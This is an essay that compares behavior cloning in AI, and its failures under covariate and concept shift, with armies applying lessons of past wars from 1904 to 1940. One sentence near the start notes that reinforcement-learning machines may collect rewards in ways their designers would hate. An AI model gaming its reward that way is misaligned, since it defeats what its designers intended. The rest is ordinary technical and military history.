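# Imitation of Past Human Decisions as a Source of Failure under New Conditions

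## Copying past decisions, and what can change

Imitating past decisions means deciding what to do now by repeating what people did before in situations that looked similar. Armies do this when they write the lessons of the last war into manuals, car companies when they train a program to steer like the human drivers they recorded, and hospitals when they install software fitted to old patient records. The practice works well while new situations resemble the old ones. When they no longer do, the copied decisions can go badly wrong, and the people who rely on them may take a long time to find out. Armies have been failing in this way for more than a century. Artificial intelligence (AI) has a shorter record, but its engineers have developed precise terms for what goes wrong, and many of them apply to armies too.

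### Doctrine, policy and cloning

Doctrine is the way of acting that an organization draws from past experience, writes down and teaches. An army sets out its doctrine in field regulations, training manuals and staff-college courses, and this doctrine gives a lieutenant who has never been under fire a reasonable idea of what to do. NATO defines doctrine as the fundamental principles that guide its forces' actions, and adds that it "requires judgement in application".

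In machine learning the nearest thing to doctrine is a policy: a rule, often a trained neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Engineers can write a policy by hand, or they can build one from demonstrations, which are recorded human decisions, each paired with the situation in which a person made it. A half-hour drive, sampled ten times a second, yields 18,000 such pairs. Imitation learning means training a policy to act as the demonstrations do. Behavior cloning is its simplest form, and treats the whole matter as prediction: given the situation, guess what the human did. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) writes the objective in this way:

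$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j,\ f(s_j,\theta)\big)$$

Here $s_j$ is the situation in the $j$-th recorded pair, $a_j$ is what the human did in it, and $M$ is the number of pairs. The policy's adjustable numbers are $\theta$, and a neural network may have millions of them. The policy's output in situation $s_j$ is $f(s_j,\theta)$, and the loss, $\ell$, measures how far that output is from the human's action. "Arg min" picks out $\theta^*$, the value of $\theta$ that makes the average loss smallest.

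For a steering angle, the loss is usually the squared difference between the policy's angle and the human's. For a choice among a few actions, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the human's choice. If the human braked and the policy gave braking a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. With a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to lower the average loss.

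Under the formula, the human's action counts as correct because the human took it, whether or not the drive went well. The average also weights each situation by how often the human met it, so a situation that appears once in 100,000 pairs gets a weight of 1/100,000, however dangerous it is.

### Why copying usually makes sense

Copying is often the best option available, despite its risks. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives. An engineer can try to specify the right action for every possible situation, which quickly becomes intractable. Or the engineer can use reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and reward. This requires a numerical reward that captures what people want, and the machine may find ways to collect it that its designers would hate. It also requires trials, which for a car on a public road include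 crashes and for an army are wars. Showing the machine what to do can be easier, cheaper and safer than either alternative.

Past decisions also contain knowledge that nobody has managed to write down. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup, which a person can demonstrate but can't state. The survey also describes robomimic, a comparison of six learning methods on eight robot manipulation tasks. Human demonstrations were enough to solve tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods could not.

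However, copying limits how well a learner can perform. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the aim as replicating the expert, generally not outperforming it. Gao and colleagues describe HIL-SERL, a robot system that started from 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practiced with rewards and human corrections. Its mean success rate reached 100%, against 49.7% for a baseline that only imitated. Copying can therefore be a good way to start if further learning follows, though its value also depends on how fast conditions change.

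### Three kinds of change

A commuter drives the same road to work every morning. At one junction the light is often red. State law allows a right turn on red, so the commuter stops, checks for traffic and turns. A company records a summer of these drives, all in daylight, and trains a driving policy on the camera images.

When winter comes, the commuter starts leaving before dawn, and the images are dark and full of headlight glare. They are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. The right actions are the same as before, since drivers still follow the bend and stop at a red light. This is called a covariate shift. The frequency of each situation $X$, written $P(X)$, has changed, but the right action $Y$ given the situation, written $P(Y \mid X)$, has not. The policy may manage if it learned in the summer to rely on lane markings, but probably will not if it learned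 to rely on the color of sunlit asphalt.

Now suppose it is still summer and the road is unchanged. On a bend, the policy steers a few centimeters too far to the right. The next image shows the car closer to the shoulder than the commuter ever drove, and the recordings contain no example of steering back from there, so the next error is likely to be larger. A policy-induced shift is a covariate shift that occurs when a policy's own errors lead it into situations the humans never entered. Many textbooks, including the one by Gammelli and colleagues, discuss it simply as covariate shift, but the cause matters in practice because a company that monitored the road for changes would not detect this shift.

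In the third version, the legislature bans right turns on red from the first of July. The ban covers every junction in the state, so the town puts up no signs. On the second of July the camera shows a red light, a dry road and no cross traffic, as before, but the right action is now to stop and wait rather than stop and turn. This is a concept shift, in which a situation looks familiar but the right action in it has changed. In its pure form, $P(X)$ stays fixed and $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. Researchers who work on data streams call this real drift or concept drift, and call a change in $P(X)$ alone virtual drift.

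Both kinds of change also occur outside driving. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) considers a controller that sets traffic lights from the number of vehicles in each lane. Heavier traffic than in the training data is a covariate shift. If the same vehicle count is followed by a very different build-up of traffic over the next few minutes than it was in training, that is a concept shift. In medicine, *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a revised treatment protocol, after which patients with the same recorded features have different outcomes than before.

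Real cases rarely involve only one change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* treats joint shifts, in which several things change together, as the most realistic category. The change at the commuter's junction would probably become a joint shift, because drivers who obey the ban wait in the right-hand lane and form queues that the summer recordings don't contain. Changes also differ in pace. A law takes effect overnight, but if police had enforced the ban at a few more junctions each month, the old and new rules would have coexisted for a while, and a single day's driving would have revealed little.

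The boundary between concept shift and covariate shift is slightly arbitrary, because it depends on what was recorded. If the company had recorded the law in force alongside each image, the ban would have appeared as an unfamiliar input, and the change would have been a covariate shift. In many concept shifts, the right action always depended on some fact that nobody thought to record because it never varied during recording.

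### Why concept shift is hardest to notice

An obvious way to guard a copied policy is to check whether its inputs still look like the old ones. This works fairly well for a covariate shift, such as a change from bright images to dark ones, but it cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the inputs stay the same.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran the check on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club, covering 11 years. Four monitors tracked a credit-scoring model without data on whether borrowers repaid. Two followed the borrowers' characteristics and the model's scores, and two followed measures of the model's confidence. When Solozobov distorted the borrowers' characteristics, the monitor for those characteristics moved by as much as 1.84 on an index where a common industry rule treats 0.2 as drift. When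 Solozobov changed only the link between characteristics and repayment, which is a concept shift, all four monitors moved by exactly zero in every period. Monitors without repayment data cannot respond to a change in repayment alone, and Solozobov presents the result as a check on the logic. It still illustrates how a concept shift can go undetected by such monitors.

The model's own confidence does not help detect the change either. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank stocks, includes a theorem on scores that estimate, from the inputs, how wrong each prediction is likely to be. Under a strict concept shift, no way of adding up these scores detects the change better than a coin toss. In the junction example, the policy's confidence in its right turn is the same in July as it was in June.

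Outcomes do reveal a concept shift. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to infer the change from a fall in performance. This requires checking decisions against their outcomes, which often arrive late. Solozobov gives delays of 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. Flagging input changes more readily does not make up for the delay, because inputs change all the time without doing harm. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in use in which every statistical test for changed inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered to operations.

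A concept shift is also hard to correct once it is found. A policy learns from its data which action is right in each situation, so after the shift the old recordings are wrong, not just incomplete. Training on more of them makes the policy more confident in the wrong actions. For that reason, *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students have learned, calls this kind of change perhaps the hardest to adapt to.

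### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration pairs an action with the sensor readings at the time, but does not include the person's reasons. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* points out that a human operator can supply such pairs without anyone having access to the operator's thinking, and this is much of what makes them easy to collect. When the commuter turned right on red because the law allowed it, the recordings captured the turn but not the reason for it.

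Records of past decisions may lack facts that the person used. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a small example. A driver follows another car, watches its tail light, and speeds up only when the car ahead is not braking. The car ahead brakes half the time. The driver gets it right every time and earns the full reward, $\alpha$. A drone films the scene from above, but its footage does not show the tail light. A model trained on the footage to imitate the driver can learn only that the driver sped up half the time, so it speeds up at random half the time. It is right in half the cases and earns $0.5\alpha$, and more footage from the same drone would not improve this.

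Conversely, Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that if the recordings contain everything the expert acted on, and no hidden factor influences both the action and the result, a clone that reproduces the expert's choices will perform as well on average as the expert. This guarantee applies to the environment in which the expert worked and no longer holds after a concept shift.

The third omission is the options that the person weighed and rejected. A recording shows only the action taken at each moment, not whether the next-best option was nearly as good or would have been disastrous. This omission causes problems even when conditions stay the same. Gao and colleagues describe people who pick up a cup sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the rim. Both grips work, but a policy that minimizes squared error aims for the average of the two and grips neither. On one insertion task with a one-millimeter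 tolerance, a method that could represent alternatives separately succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for plain averaging.

Recordings can contain too much information as well as too little. Demonstrators hesitate and overshoot turns, and a model that copies them faithfully does the same. Much of the sensor data has no bearing on the task, and Gammelli and colleagues list separating relevant from irrelevant detail among the field's central difficulties.

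### Armies and machines side by side

The parts of the two histories line up as follows.

| | Army | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the copied decisions | Past campaigns | Training data |
| What the copying produces | Doctrine | Policy |
| Where it meets new conditions | A new war | Deployment |

Doctrine usually includes the reasons for its rules, while a cloned policy reproduces only the actions. Language models are a partial exception, because the text they learn from is full of people's reasons. In 1998, the Canadian Army described its doctrine as an account of "how the army thinks about fighting, not how to fight". A driver whose manual reads "turn right on red, since state law permits it" can work out what to do when the law changes. Officers may skip the reasons, or drill the rule for so long that they forget them. But if written reasons help, armies should catch some concept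 shifts that cloned policies miss, and the historical record can be used to check this.

Four questions make it possible to compare an infantry regulation with a robotaxi:

1. What was copied? Armies and engineers both select, and what they leave out of the copy can matter as much as what they keep.
2. What had changed? The answer may be the situations, the right action in them, or nothing except where the policy's own errors had led it.
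3. Which novelty signals existed? A novelty signal is any observation available at the time that showed conditions had changed. The ticket in the mail is one, and so is a newspaper report of the new law, which no camera on the car would have picked up. Facts that came to light only afterwards do not count.
4. What adaptation followed? Somebody may have rewritten the rule, retrained the policy, handed the decision back to a person or done nothing, and it matters how long that took and what the delay cost.

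## European armies and the lessons of the Russo-Japanese War, 1904–1918

In February 1904 Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, a fortified harbor in Manchuria, starting a war that lasted a year and a half. Both armies had machine guns and modern artillery, and the Western powers sent officers to see what these weapons did in battle. *Bias, Rejection of Military History Stunts Growth* (RealClearHistory, 2022) recounts that Lieutenant General Sir Ian Hamilton, the senior observer from the British Indian Army, traveled with the Japanese as they advanced north from Korea and saw them repeatedly beat the Russians. Ten years later the observers' own armies went to war in Europe and met the same weapons in far greater numbers.

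### What the observers reported

The observers described infantry who dug trenches, strung barbed wire in front of them and guarded the wire with machine guns. Wenger, in *Lessons Not Learned*, an article in the Austrian army's journal, finds many parallels between the fight for Port Arthur and the trench warfare of 1914–18. The observers also saw indirect fire. Gunners had traditionally placed their guns where they could see the target, but in Manchuria they also fired from behind hills while someone with a view of the target corrected their aim. The enemy had trouble finding these hidden guns.

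In 2006 Jonathan Bailey, a historian and retired British general, published a study of what became of these reports. The Modern War Institute at West Point, revisiting his argument, writes that the observers seem to have identified every important tactical lesson and that many lobbied their armies to act. A French study concluded that even brave troops who accepted any number of deaths could almost never break through a front protected by powerful weapons and field defenses. In 1906 General Sir John French, who led the British army to France in 1914, predicted a stationary war of firepower in which troops could maneuver only at night.

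Ignorance of the war's lessons therefore explains little. HistoryNet calls it "laughable" to suppose that the generals of 1914 had missed them, since staff officers in every great power had studied the reports in detail. The new weapons had produced something close to a concept shift, in which an enemy position on a ridge was still a familiar sight to any European officer, but the right way to deal with it had changed. Observers had recorded the differences and their reports had reached headquarters, where officers disagreed about what followed from them.

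### Why staffs kept faith in the attack

The Japanese had attacked and won, though they suffered almost 60,000 casualties in taking Port Arthur. An officer who judged tactics by results could reasonably conclude that attacks on trenches succeed if the attacker is willing to accept heavy losses. Some observers reported that a defender would sooner or later give way to a determined attacker. Others watched the same battles and reported how strong the defense had become. Bailey thinks the Japanese succeeded only where Russian morale collapsed. If so, their victories were poor evidence that attacks would succeed against an enemy who held firm.

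The Modern War Institute notes that the Japanese changed their methods during the war, a detail that reports of victory can easily omit. Bailey likens the later methods to German assault tactics of 1917, not to the massed advances of 1914. A European army that wanted to copy the winner would have needed to copy those later methods, which few officers in 1914 had practiced.

Bailey blames the failure on political intrigue, social attitudes, military orthodoxy and wishful thinking. The French general Oscar de Négrier, who had observed the war, complained that education had made Frenchmen timid. In Britain, traditionalists brought back the cavalry lance in 1907, and Douglas Haig, the future British commander in France, feared that dismounting to shoot would hurt the cavalry's morale. Once officers had decided that courage was the answer to firepower, they took reports of heavier fire as an argument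 for more courage, so probably no report from Manchuria could have changed their minds.

Nordlund (2013), in a master's thesis on the war's reception in Britain, warns that the "lessons not learned" approach judges the Russo-Japanese War with the hindsight of 1914. Officers in 1905 had to weigh that war against several others, and the side that attacked had won it.

### The French doctrine of attack

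French officers had their own reason to prefer attacking. Prussia and its German allies had defeated France in 1870–71 and taken Alsace and part of Lorraine, and a later generation blamed the defeat on a drift toward defensive fighting. Lieutenant Colonel Louis de Grandmaison, who ran the general staff's operations branch, argued that France had lost because it had stopped using Napoleon's methods, and called for large formations to maneuver rapidly and strike fast. The Germans drew much the same doctrine from their victory. Lupfer (1981), in *The Dynamics of Doctrine*, a study of German tactics written for the US Army, describes how the war taught them to value rapid mobilization and aggressive movement, and how they neglected defense in training.

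The French version became known as *offensive à outrance*, or attack to excess. Its supporters knew that modern rifles and guns had made it far more dangerous to cross open ground, but they reasoned that victory would go to the side with the stronger will, so troops had to press every attack to the limit. In 1911 the head of the army, General Victor-Constant Michel, proposed instead to meet a German advance with a million men on a line from Verdun to Antwerp. He lost his post over the proposal. Joseph Joffre took over, removed commanders who favored defense, issued regulations that put the attack first and planned an immediate invasion of Alsace and Lorraine. The plan was also meant to help France's ally Russia, which needed Germany to be busy in the west.

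As the doctrine spread, it lost its original limits. Grandmaison had lectured to senior officers, evidently about handling very large formations, but the lectures could also be read as a call to headlong attack at every level. His earlier book on infantry tactics would have encouraged that reading, because it seemed to dismiss any attack without the bayonet.

In August 1914 French infantry attacked in Lorraine and the Ardennes. The usual estimate is that about 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August alone. Over the month the army lost more than 200,000 men killed, wounded or missing. Many of the dead were its most determined young officers. Grandmaison was wounded three times within 24 hours and was killed in action the following February. Meanwhile the main German force came through Belgium, as Michel had expected, and Joffre had left that frontier thinly held.

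Before the war, younger British artillery officers urged the army to adopt indirect fire, but Colonel John Headlam and other senior officers blocked it. The Modern War Institute quotes Bailey's account of the battle of Le Cateau on 26 August 1914. Headlam, by then a brigadier general, placed five brigades of guns in the open, 50 to 200 meters from the infantry's front line. When two battery commanders moved their guns under cover, he ordered them back. The British lost the battle after eight hours of bombardment. Headlam helped modernize the artillery's methods in 1915, but in the official history he later wrote of the period, he said only that indirect fire had been impractical before the war.

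The historian Michael Howard doubted that doctrine was the main cause of the worst losses. He attributed them to inefficiency, inexperience and the difficulty of combining fire and movement on such a scale. This is plausible for the mass armies of 1914, which few people knew how to run, but it does not explain Le Cateau, where a commander overruled two officers who had already found the better answer.

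### From front-line reports to a German manual

By the end of 1914, trenches ran from Switzerland to the English Channel. Over the next four years the German army revised its doctrine twice, for defense in the winter of 1916–17 and for attack a year later. Lupfer describes both revisions in detail.

The German army's old defensive rule was to "hold on to whatever can be held". This seemed sensible because newspapers magnified every lost village and commanders feared that permission to retreat would weaken discipline. But it packed men into the front trench, well within range of Allied guns. In the summer of 1916 the British opened their offensive on the Somme with more than 1.6 million shells. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of staff, still insisted on holding the front line, and the high command dismissed officers who failed to retake lost trenches.

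Front-line units began to change their defensive tactics before the high command did. German divisions wrote lessons reports after battle, but in January 1916 the high command forbade units to exchange them without approval. Defence-in-Depth's *Horizontal Military Innovation and Lessons Reports* (2015) describes how the ban broke down on the Somme. A division lasted at most two weeks there when the fighting was heaviest, and 96 divisions, about three-quarters of the German army in the west, fought in the battle. Divisions leaving the front told their neighbors what had worked, and those about to go in asked for the latest reports. Units moved out of trenches, which aircraft could spot, and into scattered shell holes. They also thinned the front line and kept troops back for counterattacks.

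At the end of August 1916 Paul von Hindenburg replaced Falkenhayn. Erich Ludendorff became Hindenburg's deputy and in practice directed operations. Ludendorff had won large victories in the east with prewar methods, but wrote that he had to adapt to "new conditions" in the west. He toured the front and asked each unit's chief of staff for an honest report. Hermann von Kuhl, chief of staff of the northern army group, sent officers to watch battles and had them fill in questionnaires afterwards. Kuhl also invited front-line officers to headquarters to speak freely, though they were reluctant at first.

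The reports contradicted each other. Most units liked the shell holes, but some complained that the holes made it harder to control troops and support them with artillery. One army on the Somme put its heavy guns under corps headquarters, while its neighbor assigned its heavy guns to divisions. A conference of senior staff officers in September exposed the disagreements, and interim instructions later that month obscured them without resolving them. *The Introduction of New German Defensive Tactics in 1916-1917* (Cowan, 2019) describes how the high command then summoned General von Höhn, a division commander, straight from the battle to write a draft of a manual. The staff officers in charge, Max Bauer and Hermann Geyer, had little combat experience, and Höhn's name probably made their manual easier to accept.

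The high command issued the manual, *Principles of Command in the Defensive Battle*, on 1 December 1916. Its aim was to make the attackers exhaust themselves while the defenders saved their strength, and troops no longer had to hold ground at all costs. In the developed system, which took shape over 1917, the defense worked in stages:

1. A few men in an outpost zone, 500 to 1,000 meters deep, gave warning and broke up patrols. Under shellfire they could move sideways, forward or back, provided that they later regained the position.
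2. The main fight took place in a battle zone two or more kilometers deep. Machine guns in hidden strongpoints, often on the far side of a slope, opened fire on attackers who had moved beyond the view of their own artillery observers.
3. Reserves counterattacked at once, before the attackers could organize their new position. The commander on the spot controlled any reinforcements, whatever the rank of their own commander.

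Lupfer presents the manual as a new doctrine, drawn from experience at the front. Cowan, who compared its successive editions, thinks the first codified existing practice, much of which had evolved on the Somme. Cowan's description seems better, but the manual was no less useful for that, because a division moving to a new sector needed to know that its neighbors would fight the same way.

The argument continued after publication. Fritz von Lossberg, the most experienced defensive expert in the army, had run the staff of the First Army on the Somme and believed that soldiers should hold their positions to the death. In January 1917 the high command circulated that army's report, although it contradicted the manual on this point. Lupfer saw this as a sign of healthy tolerance, but Cowan points out that new infantry regulations in February also ordered squads to hold out to the last man, so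 officers now had conflicting instructions on when they could withdraw. Geyer later wrote that the First Army's rigid line had seriously hindered the German war effort.

### Schools, battle and revision

The German high command opened schools behind the front in February and March 1917. Commanders and staff officers came for a week, 60 to 100 at a time, heard the new methods explained and watched troops demonstrate them. Instructors invited them to object and suggest changes. Between 500 and 600 officers may have passed through by mid-April. Training the troops was harder, because they also had to dig trenches and carry out a withdrawal. On 28 March, one division that would face the British at Arras was still issuing orders based on the old tactics.

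The British attacked at Arras on 9 April after firing some 2.7 million shells, and the Germans suffered a serious defeat. German artillery supported counterattacks too late, and the reserves were too far back. Ludendorff feared that seven months of work had failed, but after telephoning officers who had fought there, he decided that the principles were sound and the troops had not applied them. This conclusion suited him because he had sponsored the manual, but the next few days supported it. He sent Lossberg to reorganize the sector, and Lossberg gave up ground where the terrain required it, although he had previously argued against doing so. On 14 April, British battalions attacked at 5:30 a.m. and were back where they had started by 8:00, having lost two-thirds of their leading units.

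Two days later the French attacked on the Aisne under Robert Nivelle, who had retaken ground at Verdun in late 1916 with limited attacks behind a rolling barrage, a curtain of shellfire that moved forward ahead of the infantry. "We have the formula," Nivelle declared after becoming commander in chief, and he planned to repeat the method on a far larger scale. There were many signs that conditions had changed. The Germans had withdrawn to new positions in March, and French headquarters ignored reports of a new method of defense. Nivelle even knew that the Germans had captured his plan. But according to Lupfer, the French command tolerated no skepticism and approved of subordinates in proportion to their optimism.

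On 16 April the barrage moved faster than the infantry could follow, and hidden machine guns caught the French from every side, even from behind. German gunners had held their fire until the assault troops gathered, so the French thought they had silenced the guns. The failure led to mutinies, and Nivelle lost his command. Nivelle's method was only a few months old, but the Germans had spent those months changing their defenses to defeat attacks of this kind. In war, opponents deliberately create concept shifts, and a successful method gives them a reason to do so.

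The Germans treated their own successes more carefully. At Arras the 3rd Bavarian Division's commander, Karl von Wenninger, had ordered a traditional front trench. Subordinates objected that aircraft would see it, and Wenninger let them fight from shell holes. The division lost little more than a third as many men as it had on the Somme. Wenninger lectured on the battle to about 1,500 officers and warned that it was one division's experience in one set of circumstances. When the northern army group proposed even looser tactics for everyone, the neighboring army group replied that these suited open ground but would have lost it two vital positions. In June the high command chose a middle course, and in September it issued a longer edition of the manual.

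The new German defense still suffered six heavy local defeats between June and November 1917, by Cowan's count. The British and French had learned to take a shallow strip of ground, stop, and destroy the counterattack with artillery. In October the Germans responded by putting more men in the front line, but they reversed the change after casualties rose. By then the high command had made parts of its doctrine binding and had restricted the free exchange of reports on lessons learned, because units complained of too much paperwork.

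### The assault tactics of 1918

Late in 1917 Russia was leaving the war and American troops had yet to arrive in strength, so Germany had one last chance to win in the west. The high command decided on 11 November to attack in the spring and issued a manual, *The Attack in Position Warfare*, two months later. Geyer wrote much of it, and again most of the ideas already existed. Since 1915 Captain Willy Rohr's assault battalion had practiced advancing in small groups with light machine guns, grenades and flamethrowers, and other units had learned its methods through training courses. A French captain, André Laffargue, had written a pamphlet recommending sudden, deep attacks that left strongpoints to later waves. The French army had distributed it for information only. The Germans captured a copy in 1916, translated it at once and gave it to their troops.

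Georg Bruchmüller's artillery methods came from the eastern front. He replaced bombardments of several days with a few hours of intense fire on headquarters, telephone lines and batteries, meant to paralyze the defenders rather than kill them all. To achieve surprise, gunners had to hit their targets without firing trial shots. Captain Pulkowsky devised a method of testing each gun for its individual error and correcting for the day's weather. Several headquarters insisted that this was impossible, so the artillery school tested the method extensively. Pulkowsky then taught it to some 6,000 officers and sergeants.

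On 21 March 1918 nearly 6,000 guns opened fire on the British front, and the infantry attacked five hours later. By Lupfer's figures, the Germans took about 140 square miles in 24 hours, while the Allies had taken 98 square miles in 140 days on the Somme. Each side lost almost 40,000 men on the first day, and 21,000 of the British losses were prisoners. The British had recently copied the German defensive system from captured manuals. They had adopted its layout of zones without fully understanding the role of the counterattack troops, and had not changed their training and command enough to make the system work.

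The attack did not win the war. Guns and supplies could not keep up across broken ground, and French reinforcements arrived by truck. Hungry German soldiers stopped to loot Allied depots. Too many divisions waited for permission to advance, contrary to the doctrine. Under the manual, leading units also kept attacking without relief to maintain momentum, which used up the best troops. Only 56 of the 192 German divisions in the west had received full equipment and training for the attack. Ludendorff tried again in other sectors until July. On 27 May the Germans advanced twelve miles against a French general who had disobeyed orders by crowding his troops into the forward trenches, but they had no comparable success against French units arrayed in depth.

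The Strategy Bridge's *The Three Types of Organizational Learning* attributes the German defeat largely to a failure to learn at the operational and strategic levels, where commanders link battles into campaigns and campaigns to the aims of the war. Better assault tactics could not replace the lost divisions or match Allied industry. Tactical learning also did not last without upkeep, and Cowan notes that some mistakes the army had corrected in 1917 returned in 1918.

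Lupfer considers the Germans the best learners of the war. Philpott and Boff, in *Transforming War, 1914–1918*, argue that the French, British and German armies each adapted quickly, in ways that suited their different military cultures. The last months of the war support their argument. From August 1918 the Allies attacked with short bombardments, tanks and aircraft, and the exhausted German army could not stop them. The French came out of the war convinced of the power of artillery and built their next doctrine around it.

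## The French army's step-by-step battle in 1940

On 10 May 1940 Germany attacked France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Six weeks later France signed an armistice, although many people had thought its army the best in Europe. Each side had about 2,400 tanks, according to the historian Robert Doughty in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*. The French also had a detailed doctrine, which they had taken from the battles that won the previous war. They called it *bataille conduite*, which historians writing in English call the methodical battle.

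### How the methodical battle worked

Artillery came first. Philippe Pétain, the most respected French general of the First World War, liked to say that the cannon conquers and the infantry occupies. An attack went roughly like this:

1. A senior headquarters drew phase lines across the map, set a time for reaching each one and assigned targets to the guns.
2. The guns bombarded the first stretch of ground. Infantry then advanced over it, usually for a kilometer or two, and the tanks kept to the infantry's pace.
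3. At the phase line everyone stopped while the staff prepared fire on the next stretch. After four or five kilometers the guns had to move up, and the attack waited for them.

In defense, officers relied on *colmatage*, or plugging. If the enemy broke through, they moved reserves into his path and closed the gap. They counterattacked only when infantry, tanks and artillery were ready to act together.

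All of this had worked before. On the Somme in 1916, General Marie-Émile Fayolle, a former professor of artillery tactics, already supported a methodical approach, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. After Nivelle's failure in April 1917, Pétain took over the army and rebuilt its confidence with limited attacks behind enormous bombardments. At La Malmaison that October, the guns fired for six days before the infantry moved. Central control suited such battles because a headquarters had to command hundreds of guns to mass their fire. It could do this by telephone because the front moved so little that engineers had time to lay cable.

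The French practice of plugging gaps dated from the spring of 1918, when reserves had time to close the gaps that the German offensives opened. Tanks had also done well in support of infantry. In the French counterattack at Soissons that July, 571 tanks helped drive a deep wedge into the German advance on Paris (Corum, 1994, *A Clash of Military Cultures*).

According to *A Policy of Defeat* (Campbell and McIntyre, 2018), the French army never made a full study of the First World War and took these examples from a few selected battles of 1918, all of them victories. The German army, which had lost, set at least 57 committees to work on the whole war, including its defeats. In every French example, the enemy had moved slowly enough after a breakthrough for the reserves to catch him, and because this never varied, nobody had reason to write it down.

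The doctrine also suited the army that France could raise. Ng notes in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”* that the First World War had cut the birth rate so far that France had almost half as many recruits in 1936–40 as it should have had. From 1928 to 1935 conscripts served for only one year. Commanders wanted to save lives, and it was reasonable to think that a briefly trained reservist could follow a timetable more easily than improvise.

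The way the high command protected the doctrine from criticism was harder to defend. In 1935 General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the army, made the high command the sole judge of doctrine, and officers had to submit their articles and lectures for approval. The following year, a commission revising the main manual accepted that motor vehicles would speed up battle somewhat, but saw no reason to change how commanders controlled the fighting.

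### Telephones and the cost of waiting

The French army planned to fight by timetable, so it had little use for radios. Corum, citing Doughty, reports that the French military spent 0.15% of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939. Much of the radio equipment went to the fixed forts of the Maginot Line on the German border. By 1940 every German tank had a radio, but Corum writes that only the heavy French tanks did.

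Porch (2022), in *France in the Age of Total War*, adds that many officers preferred runners, flags and carrier pigeons to radio, and that the army was almost phobic about German eavesdropping. During the quiet winter of 1939–40 the high command imposed a radio blackout, which prevented its British allies from fully testing their command system. The lack of radios then became an argument for the step-by-step doctrine, since an army without them could hardly fight any other way.

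Requests for artillery fire went by telephone to a central post, which ranked them and assigned the guns. A battery might be ten kilometers from its post, at the end of a single telephone line that shells kept cutting. According to Porch, Captain Paul Gail saw German infantry crossing a canal in boats near Dunkirk between eight and nine in the morning on 31 May. They were two kilometers away, out of range of his guns, so he asked the heavier batteries to fire. Those batteries fired the next day, long after the Germans had moved on.

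### Warnings about the Ardennes

Gamelin expected the main German attack in central Belgium and planned to meet it there with his best mobile forces. Weaker divisions held the river Meuse around Sedan, behind the wooded hills of the Ardennes. French headquarters had several signs that the location and speed of the German attack might differ from those of past attacks.

| Date | Signal | Who received it | What followed |
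|---|---|---|---|
| 1936–39 | Reports from Spain on dive bombing in support of troops | Air force and army staffs | Little change in air tactics |
| 1938 | A map exercise in which the Germans came through the Ardennes | Gamelin | He thought it too pessimistic |
| September 1939 onward | Accounts of the Polish campaign | Gamelin and the high command | New armored divisions, under the old doctrine |
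| 13 and 15 March 1940 | Reports of bridging equipment and tanks near Luxembourg | French intelligence | No change in the main plan |
| March 1940 | A parliamentary report on weak defenses at Sedan | General Charles Huntziger of the Second Army | He dismissed it |
| 10–12 May 1940 | Sightings from the air of long columns in the Ardennes | Headquarters of the northern armies | Some reserves moved toward Sedan |

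General André Prételat, who ran the 1938 exercise, estimated that German forces could reach the Meuse 60 hours after crossing the border. In 1940 they took about that long. But his exercise was one scenario among many, and an exercise shows only that its author thinks an attack is possible.

Poland was better evidence because the Germans had fought there. General Paul Armengaud, a French air force officer who watched the campaign, warned Gamelin that German tanks and aircraft would break through on a narrow front and exploit the gap at once. Many French officers replied that Poland had long open borders and few modern fortifications, which was true but had little bearing on how fast German tanks would move once they were through.

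The French did learn something from Poland. Porch writes that they grouped some of their tanks in new armored divisions in January and April 1940, which left these units only weeks or months to train. French doctrine still confined the divisions to set-piece battles. The Germans were more critical of their own victory. Rothbrust (1988), in *The Cut of the Scythe*, reports that German leaders rated their infantry far below the standard of 1914 and found faults in how tanks and infantry worked together. The Germans spent the winter correcting these faults.

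The signals of March 1940 concerned where the Germans would attack. Weapons and Warfare describes the intelligence about bridging equipment and tanks near Luxembourg, on the way to the Ardennes. That month Gamelin extended his plan northward and committed the Seventh Army, previously his main reserve, to an advance toward Breda in the Netherlands. Huntziger, whose army held Sedan, also had the politician Pierre Taittinger's report on its weak defenses. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, Huntziger said on 7 May that he did not believe the Germans would "ever consider attacking" there.

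By then the Germans were assembling an enormous force opposite him. Fire and Fury's *The Battle on the Aisne River in May-June 1940* counts 2,465 armored vehicles, including 1,762 tanks, in the forces that came through the Ardennes. French airmen reported columns on the roads, some with their headlights on at night, and General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the northeastern front, responded by sending reserve divisions toward Sedan. But French commanders thought the Germans would need several days at the river to bring up heavy artillery, as a French army would have done, whereas the Germans used bombers instead.

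### Sedan, 12–15 May

German general Heinz Guderian led three panzer (armored) divisions to Sedan, while Erwin Rommel led another to the Meuse near Dinant, farther north. French general Pierre Lafontaine's 55th Infantry Division defended Sedan with poorly equipped reservists. General Jean Flavigny commanded the stronger reserves that arrived behind it.

| Time | French action | German action |
|---|---|---|
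| 12 May, around midnight | Defenders have left a weir at Houx, near Dinant, intact | Some of Rommel's men cross on foot |
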